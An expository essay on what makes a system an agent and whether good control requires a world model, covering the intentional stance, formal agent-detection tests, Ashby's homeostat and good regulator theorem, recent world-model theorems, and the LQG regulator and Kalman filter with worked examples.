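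Talking about beliefs helps organise the search for the fault, but a plumber could check two sensors and a valve without it. The only gain here is brevity. McCarthy's more convincing argument is that thermostats measure and represent temperature in many ways, and "it believes the room is too cold" describes what they have in common. This argument is even stronger for large computer programs, because nobody can easily inspect their current state or follow every step.

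Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett later called this approach the intentional stance. As Stephen Stich puts the view in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts if assuming it has beliefs and desires is useful for predicting what it will do. On this view, people don't need to inspect the object further to find out whether it really has beliefs.

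Jonathan Bennett wanted a stricter condition. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways in response to many sensory inputs. The explanation "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" reveals what these episodes have in common, which a physiological account of each episode, though possible, would not. Bennett called this the unity condition.

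A thermostat seems to fail Bennett's condition. Every time it turns on the heating, the same contact closes for the same reason, so the mechanism already unifies the behaviour. A house system that could run the boiler, close the shutters or draw warm air from another room would come closer to passing, because "it keeps the room at 20 degrees" would then connect actions with different mechanisms. The simple test of usefulness misses this distinction, which explains why calling a thermostat an agent, as Russell does, tells us so little. To decide whether a system passes, one still has to judge which mechanisms count as different.

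### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They treat a system as something that receives inputs and produces outputs. A *device* hypothesis specifies which outputs follow which inputs. An *agent* hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually choose the best action for reaching it. If an observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, then after watching the system,

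$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent hypotheses, and $M_d$ is the same average over the device hypotheses. Both averages are weighted, and simpler hypotheses may get more weight.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses let the triangle's next move depend only on its last move and on what was in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The agent hypotheses had four possible goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. The triangle even counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the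 blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to a different one. An observer who allowed for agents that switch goals would be almost certain that the triangle was an agent, but to one who allowed only for fixed goals, the same path would look more like the work of a device. The verdict therefore depended on which kinds of agent the observer had considered.

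Dennett regards the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge". The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short and predict much the same behaviour. Suppose that the goal description is three binary digits shorter and that each digit saved doubles a hypothesis's weight. The odds are then eight to one in favour of an agent. If both descriptions predict every switch correctly, the odds stay at eight to one however long the thermostat is observed, because the observations favour neither description.

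A switching rule describes McCarthy's thermostat slightly more simply than a goal does. If the thermostat's only goal were to stay close to 20 degrees, it would turn on the heating before the temperature fell to 19. An observer can account for the delay by adding a second goal of avoiding frequent switching, but that makes the description longer.

The engineer who designed the thermostat is an easier case. The engineer changes the set point when asked for a greenhouse controller and reverses the switch when asked for a freezer controller. A list of reactions to every such request would be enormous, while "designs controllers that hold the temperature the customer asks for" is short, so the calculation would favour describing the engineer as an agent.

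In both cases the observer has to decide where the system ends, what it senses and which goals to consider. The last choice matters most, because a triangle running in circles is rational if its goal is to run in circles. Restricting the permitted goals can make the question exact, as when Rudolf Kalman worked out which linear control laws are optimal for some quadratic cost.

### Reversing the heater

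Two descriptions that both fit everything a thermostat has done may still imply different things about what it would do if the world were different. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base their definition of an agent on this difference. They propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. They argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could misclassify such a rock, because that method considers only what a system actually does.

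Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it aims right, it finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it aims left, with probability 0.3. Now make the ice so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Aiming left now gives the 0.7 chance. A mouse that learns about the change and starts aiming left is adapting its policy to the effects of its actions.

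A further experiment identifies the mouse's goal. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The experiments therefore let us infer, rather than assume, both that there is an agent and what its goal is.

For the thermostat, Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. At 19 degrees the thermostat switches it on, as before. The room gets colder, so the contact stays closed and the machine keeps cooling. A thermostat with the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees would have had reason to switch the machine off, because its own sensor showed the temperature falling. By this definition the thermostat is not an agent. The same reasoning applies to the torpedo of 1943, whose purpose was supposed to be intrinsic.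 If someone reversed the connection to its rudder, it would steer away from the target.

If the engineer had known that the machine cooled the room, they would have adapted by building the thermostat with its contacts the other way round. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent, and that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This fits the suspicion behind Taylor's objection, that the goal of an inanimate thing is partly a human purpose brought in from outside.

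The two formal tests can also give different results for much more capable systems. Part of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing such a network as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy is generally not an agent once training has stopped, because it no longer adapts if the effects of its actions change. They count the training process as the agent. The dispute is over what the word "agent" should cover, since both sides agree on how the network behaves. The first usage is more convenient for predicting the network's next move, while the second is more useful as a warning that the network may not adapt when conditions change.

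The second test also leaves choices to the observer, who has to choose the variables and decide what counts as informing the system of a change. Informing a person is easy, but informing a mouse is harder. The guarantee that the procedure finds the right agents also assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change. The number of agents found can depend on the level of detail. In one common design for a learning program, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. The full analysis finds two agents in this design and a coarser analysis finds only one, and Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate.

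Once those choices are fixed, though, the result is a fact about the machine that anyone can check by reversing a heater. To pass without its designer's help, a thermostat would have to detect that its actions were making matters worse and change its own connections. Ashby built the homeostat to do something of this kind.

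## Ashby's homeostat: does good control need a model of the world?

Ashby finished the homeostat in March 1948 at Barnwood House, an English psychiatric hospital. He built it from four Royal Air Force bomb control units. Each unit had a pivoted magnet on top and put out a current proportional to the magnet's angle from its central position. This current ran through coils in the other three units and turned their magnets. The machine was stable if all four magnets came back to the centre after a push.

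Whether they came back depended on the wiring. Each incoming current passed through a switch that set its direction and a resistor that set how much of it reached the coil. In the simplest arrangement, a single unit feeds back into itself, and the magnet's angle $x$ roughly follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a x.$$

After one unit of time, a push of 10 degrees shrinks to 3.7 degrees if $a$ is −1 and grows to 27 degrees if $a$ is +1. With the homeostat's four units, many such numbers act at once, and the magnets return only if all the roots have negative real parts, as in Maxwell's governors.

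Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, and filled the positions with values from a table of random numbers instead of trying to calculate good ones. The four switches together offered $25^4$ = 390,625 ways of wiring the machine. As long as a magnet stayed within about 45 degrees of the centre, its switch did not move. Beyond that limit, the switch moved to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

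Ashby was trying to copy the way animals adapt. An animal survives only while certain quantities, which he called essential variables, stay within limits. Body temperature is one example. In the homeostat, the essential variables are the magnets' angles. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes the machine as a double feedback loop. In the first loop, the currents correct small deviations. If an essential variable still leaves its limits, the second loop rewires the machine at random. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

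In one test, Ashby reversed the connection between a single stable unit's output and its input. The current now pushed the magnet away from the centre and past the limit, so the switch moved one position, which happened to make the unit stable again. When he reversed the connection a second time, the switch went through three positions that failed before a fourth worked. So a homeostat attached to a heater that had started to cool the room could eventually change its response. The homeostat comes much closer than a thermostat to passing Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, although it adapts only after it has failed.

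In another test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, an idea he had only after building the machine. The machine became unstable and searched until it found settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again. The settings had come to depend on the fibre's presence, even though no part of the machine described the fibre or predicted what a new setting would do.

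### The cost of a blind search

A single unit with a random setting has a one in two chance of being stable, and two units with random connections have a one in four chance. Ashby tested larger sets of random numbers by hand, using Hurwitz's criterion, and concluded that people should assume a large system assembled at random is unstable unless they have evidence otherwise.

If each added unit halves the chance that a trial succeeds, and each trial takes three seconds, four units would need 16 trials on average, or 48 seconds. Twenty units would need about a million trials, or 36 days, and forty units would need about 100,000 years. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle also found that adding units lengthened the search in a computer simulation of a homeostat inside a robot.

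The delay arises because all the units must succeed at once. If forty units could settle one after another, each keeping a good setting once it found one, they would need about 80 trials, or four minutes. Ashby concluded that a brain could not be one big homeostat and must consist of partly independent parts. But completely independent parts can't solve a problem in which everything affects everything else.

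When the homeostat adapts to a second situation, it usually loses its adaptation to the first, so it has to search again if the first situation returns. It also can't avoid sudden danger, because it changes its behaviour only after an essential variable has left its limits. Ashby imagined a powerful spring that would drag the magnets from the centre whenever the machine passed through one particular state. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state, whereas an agent that could predict the spring's effect could avoid it.

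### Requisite variety

Ashby also looked for limits that apply to every regulator, however it works. Suppose a disturbance and a regulator's action can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is the disturbance minus the action, modulo 3 (add 3 if the result is negative). The regulator must keep the outcome at 0.

| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Disturbance 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
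| Disturbance 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each row contains a single 0, each in a different column. The regulator must therefore take action 0 for disturbance 0, action 1 for disturbance 1 and action 2 for disturbance 2. A regulator that can take only actions 0 and 1 fails when the disturbance is 2, because neither action gives outcome 0.

Ashby's law of requisite variety makes this general. The variety of a set is the number of different states in it. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same action, as in each column of this table, then

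$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of actions}}.$$

With three disturbances and two actions, the right-hand side is 1.5, so at least two outcomes will occur. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, repeat the law's slogan that only variety can destroy variety. They also warn against a regulator with far more states than the system it regulates, but the law sets only a minimum. Adding a fourth action to the table would not harm a regulator that never used it.

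### The good regulator theorem

The regulator in the table copies the disturbance exactly, so anyone who watched only its actions would know what the disturbances had been. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that something like this holds for regulators in general. Roger Conant was an engineer at the University of Illinois. He and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes,

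$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become harder to predict. An optimal regulator makes $H(Z)$ as small as possible. According to their theorem, the action of the *simplest* optimal regulator is a function of the state of the rest of the system. In other words, whenever the system is in the same state, the regulator does the same thing.

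For the proof, suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome 0 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 1, and that these outcomes have overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator took the first action more often and shifted the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its action in a given state only among actions that have the same outcome. Keeping just one of those actions for each state leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the regulator a function from states to actions. Conant and Ashby call this a model because the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

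We can change the table so that action 2 always works. The driver in the wind would have such an action if they could put the car in a garage.

| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Disturbance 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disturbance 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A regulator that copies the disturbance still succeeds every time, and so does one that always takes action 2, without any information about the disturbance. A third regulator, which tosses a coin between actions 0 and 2 when the disturbance is 0 and takes action 2 otherwise, is also optimal.

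The coin-tossing regulator is a counterexample to the title's claim that *every* good regulator must be a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledge in the text that some optimal regulators aren't models, but write that these are all unnecessarily complex. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) credit the mathematician John Baez and the AI researcher John Wentworth with noting the mismatch between the title and the theorem in blog posts from 2016 and 2021.

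The constant regulator is a more serious problem. It is as simple as a regulator can be, yet it meets the theorem's definition of a model, because a function may give the same value for every state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cite Wentworth on this point and conclude that a deterministic policy is no meaningful evidence of a model. Entropy is also an odd measure of success. In the first table, a regulator that always held the outcome at 1 would have zero entropy and count as optimal, even though it never achieved the goal.

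So the theorem shows that a regulator that knows the state of the system gains nothing by acting at random. Conant and Ashby went much further, concluding that model-making was now compulsory rather than optional, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. Neither conclusion follows if the "model" can be a constant.

Conant and Ashby had a better reason to value information about the world. A regulator that works from errors has to wait for an error. A cow's brain contains a centre that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. But if a stream of ice-cold air hits the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. They call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since some variation must always remain, whereas a regulator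 that detects the cause can in principle remove all of it. The human attendant has this advantage over Watt's governor, but needs to know how far to open the valve for ten looms.

### What an integrator models

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. Suppose a controller must bring the error to zero despite disturbances of a given type, even if the plant differs slightly from what its designer expected. The controller must then contain a part that can generate signals of the same type as the disturbance.

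The simplest case is a constant disturbance, such as the steady wind of 10 cm a second that left the driver 20 cm off centre. Let the driver still steer back by half the offset $y_t$, and add a held correction $z_t$ that grows each second by a tenth of the offset:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + 10 - 0.5\,y_t - z_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t + 0.1\,y_t.$$

The car drifts to 10, 15 and 16.5 cm, then comes back and settles in the centre, with the held correction at exactly 10. If the wind rises to 14, the held correction settles at 14. This is integral action, as in Jenkin's governor, and the part that adds up the errors is called an integrator. An integrator keeps its value when no error comes in, just as a steady wind keeps its strength, and in this sense it is a model of a steady wind.

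The argument depends on robustness. A driver who could measure the wind could cancel it without an integrator, but only if the steering responded exactly as expected. If the steering is 20% sharper, a driver who steers back by half the offset plus the measured wind ends up 3.3 cm upwind of centre. With the integrator, the held correction settles at 8.3 and the car still returns to the centre.

The model covers only one type of disturbance. If the wind strengthens by 1 cm a second every second, the held correction has to grow at the same rate, which it does only while the car is 10 cm off centre. To remove this error, the driver needs a second integrator that adds up the output of the first. For gusts that come and go at regular intervals, the driver needs an oscillator with the same period.

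The loose wheel in Jenkin's governor is therefore a crude model of the load. It models the load's constancy but doesn't describe the engine. Watt's governor doesn't need even this model, because it allows a lasting error.

### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers all good regulators, including the many simple robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. They treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that affect each other in discrete steps. An observer chooses a good set, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of the states in the good set form a forward-closed set, meaning that a system that starts in that smaller set never leaves it.

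McCarthy's thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The good set contains every state in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. If the thermostat reads the temperature once a minute, and the room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off, the system goes from "on at 19" to "on at 20", "off at 21", "off at 20" and back to "on at 19". These four states form a forward-closed set inside the good set, so the thermostat is a good regulator. The starting point matters, because from "on at 21" the room would warm to 22.

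The observer can now use the set to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. The thermostat is on only at 19 or 20 degrees, so when it is on, the observer says it believes the room is at 19 or 20. When it is off, the observer says it believes the room is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew the room was at 19 or 20 and then heated it for a minute would expect 20 or 21. If the reading were then 21, they would conclude that the room was at 21. The thermostat switches off at that reading and "believes" the room is at 20 or 21. This is less precise but still true, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

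Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can ascribe beliefs to it that update consistently in this way and always imply that its goal is being met. These beliefs follow from how the thermostat and the room interact, whereas McCarthy ascribed his three beliefs to a thermostat for convenience. But the observer still has to choose the agent's boundary, the goal and the forward-closed set. Virgo and colleagues place their work in the tradition of Dennett's intentional stance.

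The theorem covers everything partly because its conditions are so weak. A doorstop has only one state, but if it holds the door open, an observer can ascribe to it the single permanent belief that the door and its surroundings are in one of the acceptable states. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and advise against taking it too seriously. At the other extreme, a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects has beliefs that change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how far a given regulator is from the doorstop. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

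### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The constant regulator and the doorstop do not need a useful model because each has only one task. Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked what an agent must know to do many tasks well. They were responding to a view that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made famous in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

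The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, sees the current state completely, and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. The probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ never changes. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities with a known limit on the error. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

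The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to find the probability that a robot's push opens a certain door. The experimenter asks the robot to step left or right and then push the door ten times. After stepping left, it succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times; after stepping right, it succeeds if the door opens more than $r$ times. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most 6 openings is 35% and the chance of at most 7 is 62%. The best possible robot therefore steps right for every $r$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The experimenter sees the change at 7 out of 10 and estimates the probability as 0.7, without looking inside the robot or watching it push the door.

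Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the whole model. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.7, a depth $n$ of 101 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the bound is 0.07. At a depth of 10,001 it is 0.007. Even an agent that performs much worse than the best possible one must have an accurate model if it maintains that performance on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is almost 0.005, so the agent could be badly wrong about the transition or not know that it happens.

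Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work next, but not how likely, and its choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities. The regulators in the two tables are agents of this kind because each action succeeds or fails at once.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well on average. The result is encouraging, but 20 states are very few, and the method needs a separate series of bets for each transition.

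Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, even for programs that learn by trial without an explicit model. The homeostat can cope with a reversed connection without any information about it, as long as it can fail several times first. By contrast, the general agents in the theorem have to do well at each new goal without practising it, so they can't rely on finding the right settings by chance.

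### Acting as if, and containing

*World model* is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that people use it for video generators, learned simulators and many kinds of predictors, and notes that one can even view a policy as implicitly containing a model. Virgo and colleagues show that a good regulator acts *as if* it had beliefs about its environment. Richens and colleagues go further, showing that an experimenter who doesn't know the environment's probabilities can learn them from the agent, which wouldn't be possible with a regulator as simple as a doorstop.

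But an agent can contain this information without using it. A huge table that listed the right first step for every possible bet would pass Richens and colleagues' test without simulating anything. They accept that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent plans with its model. To find out, researchers have to search an AI system's internal activity for a pattern that tracks some feature of the world, alter the pattern, and check whether the system then behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, since expecting the behaviour to change consistently comes close to assuming a causal world model from the start.

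An agent with a single goal also contains some information about its world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy contains $n \log m$ bits, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are $5^{20}$ possible policies. If each is equally likely to be the best one in an unknown world, learning which one is best gives about 46 bits. This is far too little to determine the 1,900 independent probabilities of a world this size, which is consistent with Richens and colleagues' finding that a full model requires many goals.

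Two other papers from 2026 relax their assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to do well only on average over the bets, and lets it act partly at random. Its guarantee is therefore weaker. If the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by 2% on average, the bound on the average error never drops below 0.02, however deep the goals, because the agent may be failing at the bets that would reveal some of the probabilities.

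Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allows random choices, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin over every bet would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes then extends the theorem to agents that can't see the state of the world, and finds the result counterintuitive. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, it must know the transition probabilities to choose the right bets, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the hidden world to act optimally.

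Nayebi defines such agents' goals in terms of future observations and reaches a conclusion about memory instead. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets about what the agent will see next. An agent that does well on those bets must have a different memory after each history. For example, a driver in fog who last saw the car drifting left must remember something different from one who last saw it drifting right. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must keep a distinction that its goals never test.

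## The linear-quadratic-Gaussian regulator: acting on beliefs and costs

For one family of control problems with noisy measurements, engineers know exactly what a controller should remember and how to use that information. Their solution, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, keeps a probability distribution over the states the plant may be in, updates it with every measurement, and takes the action with the lowest expected total cost. The name refers to three assumptions: the plant responds linearly to actions, costs grow with the square of an error, and the noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve.

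Much of the theory comes from three papers that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The Apollo programme adopted it almost at once, according to *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017). Wiener had already designed a filter for separating signals from noise, largely for wartime anti-aircraft work. But his methods described a plant by its response to different frequencies, and they required a plant that never changed. Kalman described the plant by an internal state that changes from one step to the next, which suited both changing plants and digital computers.

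### Markov decision processes and Bellman's equation

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a cost or reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the plant reached that state. Whether this is true depends on what the designer includes in the state. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a motor that delivers less force when it is hot, so its temperature has to be part of the state.

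AI researchers usually write the next state as a draw from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$, while control engineers write it as a fixed function of state and action plus a disturbance. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two notations for one problem.

The difficulty is that an action affects every later cost as well as the present one. Bellman's way round this is the principle of optimality. If the cheapest route from Ely to York passes through Lincoln, then its second half must be the cheapest route from Lincoln to York. Otherwise the driver could swap in a cheaper second half and improve the whole. Let $V_t(x)$ be the lowest expected cost still to come from state $x$ at time $t$. Then

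$$V_t(x) = \min_u \big\{ c(x,u) + E[V_{t+1}(x')] \big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. This is Bellman's equation. A programmer solves it backwards, starting at the last step, where nothing remains to be paid.

Bellman's method can greatly reduce the computation needed. With two actions and 20 steps, there are more than a million sequences of actions. If the plant has 10 states, the method needs only 20 × 10 × 2 = 400 evaluations to find the best action for every state at every step. If a gust then pushes the car somewhere unexpected, the policy already gives the best action for its new position. The method requires much more computation when the state has many variables, since a grid with 100 values for each of six variables has a trillion points.

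The other classical route is the minimum principle of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin. It considers how small changes to the actions along one candidate trajectory would alter the cost. This gives conditions that the best trajectory from a particular starting point must satisfy, without a table of all the other states. But the result is a schedule of actions, which must be recalculated after a disturbance.

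### The best gain for a driver

Let the steady wind of the earlier examples give way to gusts that average zero and have a variance of 1. Once a second the driver sees the offset $x_t$ exactly and chooses a correction $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t.$$

The cost for each second is $x_t^2 + u_t^2$, so an offset of 2 cm adds four times as much as an offset of 1 cm, and steering adds to the cost too.

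In the last second the best correction is zero, because steering would only affect a later offset that isn't counted. The cost is then $x^2$. For the same reason, a driver can't minimise only the present cost every second, because they would never steer.

Now suppose that the cost to come after the next move is $p\,x^2$, ignoring the gusts for a moment. The driver has to minimise

$$x^2 + u^2 + p(x+u)^2.$$

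Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{p}{1+p}\,x,$$

and putting this back into the cost gives a new multiple of $x^2$, with

$$p_{\text{new}} = 1 + \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

Working backwards from the last second, $p$ is 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on. Far from the end of the journey it settles at the value $P$ that reproduces itself:

$$P = 1 + \frac{P}{1+P}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P^2 - P - 1 = 0.$$

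The positive solution is $P = 1.618$, the golden ratio. The gain is $K = P/(1+P) = 0.618$, and each deviation shrinks to $1 - K = 0.382$ of its size.

The gusts don't change this answer, because each one adds $P\,E[w_t^2] = P$ to the expected cost whatever the driver does. They do make the total cost of an endless journey infinite, so engineers minimise the average cost per step instead. The minimum here is 1.618. The toy driver, who steers back by half the offset and never optimised anything, averages 1.667, only 3% more. A driver who steers back by the whole offset averages 2.

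Without gusts, a 10 cm offset shrinks to 3.82 cm, then 1.46 cm. The total cost is 161.8, and the driver incurs 138.2 of it in the first second, leaving 23.6 to come. The cost to come falls at every step by exactly the cost just incurred, so it is a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that never rises while the controller runs. Vernade and colleagues point out that this links optimality to stability. Maxwell needed a separate condition to rule out growing oscillations in a governor, but this regulator can't produce them if the model of the plant is right.

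Cars and aircraft need several state variables, so $x$ and $u$ become lists of numbers and the coefficients become matrices:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost} = x_t^{\top} Q x_t + u_t^{\top} R u_t.$$

The best control law is $u_t = -K x_t$, where

$$K = (R + B^{\top}PB)^{-1}B^{\top}PA, \qquad P = Q + A^{\top}P(A - BK).$$

The equation for $P$ is a Riccati equation, and the controller is the linear-quadratic regulator. When every matrix equals 1, the Riccati equation reduces to the driver's equation.

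The same scheme can handle a steady wind. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, handles a disturbance with an unknown average by adding that average to the state, with the equation $z_{t+1} = z_t$. The regulator's estimate of $z$ then serves much the same purpose as an integrator's held correction.

### The Kalman filter

Suppose that the driver can no longer see the offset exactly and has only a noisy reading

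$$y_t = x_t + v_t,$$

where the error $v_t$ also has a variance of 1. Before each reading the driver has a prediction $m$, whose error has variance $M$. The reading and the prediction will usually disagree, and the new estimate moves part of the way from one to the other:

$$\hat{x} = m + L(y - m).$$

The error of the new estimate is $(1-L)(x-m) - Lv$, which has a variance of $(1-L)^2M + L^2$. This is smallest when

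$$L = \frac{M}{M+1},$$

and the variance is then also $M/(M+1)$. The driver steers, which shifts the car by a known amount and adds no uncertainty. Then a gust adds 1 to the variance, so the next prediction has

$$M_{\text{new}} = 1 + \frac{M}{M+1}.$$

This is the same equation as the regulator's. The variance settles at 1.618 before each reading and 0.618 after it, and the filter's gain $L$ is 0.618.

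For example, if the prediction is 2 cm to the right and the reading is 5 cm, the new estimate is 2 + 0.618 × 3 = 3.85 cm. The driver steers back by 0.618 × 3.85 = 2.38 cm and predicts an offset of 1.47 cm for the next second. In thick fog, where the readings have a variance of 100, the filter's gain falls to 0.095, so the estimate relies mostly on the prediction.

With Gaussian noise, Bayes' rule gives the same formulas. Given all the readings so far, the car's position has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\hat{x}$ and a variance of 0.618. These two numbers are the driver's belief state, and the earlier readings contain no further information about the position. If the noise isn't Gaussian, the filter still gives the best estimate that is linear in the readings.

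The matrix version can also estimate quantities that no instrument measures. It can infer a car's speed from a series of positions, because the model describes how speed changes position. At a minimum, the measurements must reveal every motion that would grow without control.

The shared equation is an instance of what Kalman called duality. The regulator's calculation runs backwards from the end of the journey, while the filter's runs forwards from the first reading. A heavy penalty on errors affects the regulator's gain in the same way that large gusts affect the filter's. Bernhard and Deschamps trace part of the correspondence to basic facts about linear equations but still find its full extent difficult to explain.

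### Acting as if the estimate were true

The filter minimises errors of estimation and the regulator minimises the cost of driving. It isn't obvious that a driver should simply feed the estimate into the control law, since the best estimate for one purpose might be the wrong one for another. The separation principle states that for this problem the simple combination is optimal:

$$u_t = -K\hat{x}_t.$$

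The proof rewrites the cost as a square. Using the equation for $P$,

$$x^2 + u^2 + P(x+u)^2 = P x^2 + (1+P)(u + Kx)^2.$$

When we add this up over the journey, the terms in $P$ cancel between each step and the next, apart from those at the two ends and the constant contribution of the gusts. In the long run, the driver can influence only the average of $(1+P)(u+Kx)^2$. With an exact view of $x$, they could make this zero. With only the readings, its expected value is

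$$(1+P)\big[(u + K\hat{x})^2 + K^2 \Sigma\big],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the belief. No action changes $\Sigma$, so the best the driver can do is to make the first square zero.

With these numbers $(1+P)K^2$ is exactly 1, so the average cost per step is $1.618 + \Sigma$, which is 2.24 on a clear day and 11.1 in the fog. A driver who applied the gain of 0.618 directly to the foggy readings would average about 102, because they would keep steering in response to errors in the readings. A driver without a filter who cut the gain to about 0.085 would average 11.4, which is almost as good. In a plant this simple, the filter's main advantage is that it lets the designer choose the two gains separately.

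The filter helps more when readings arrive late. If each reading arrives after the driver has had to steer, the driver can use the predicted offset, whose variance is 1.618. The average cost rises to 3.24, but the gain can stay the same. To predict the offset, the filter stores its own last correction, which Watt's governor could not do.

Few decisions can be split this way into estimating the state and then acting as if the estimate were true. If the driver choosing between the bridge and the valley road assumed the most likely state, that the bridge was open, they would take the bridge even when a 30% chance of closure made the valley road the better choice. The driver also couldn't act on an average of the possible states, because "open" and "closed" have no average.

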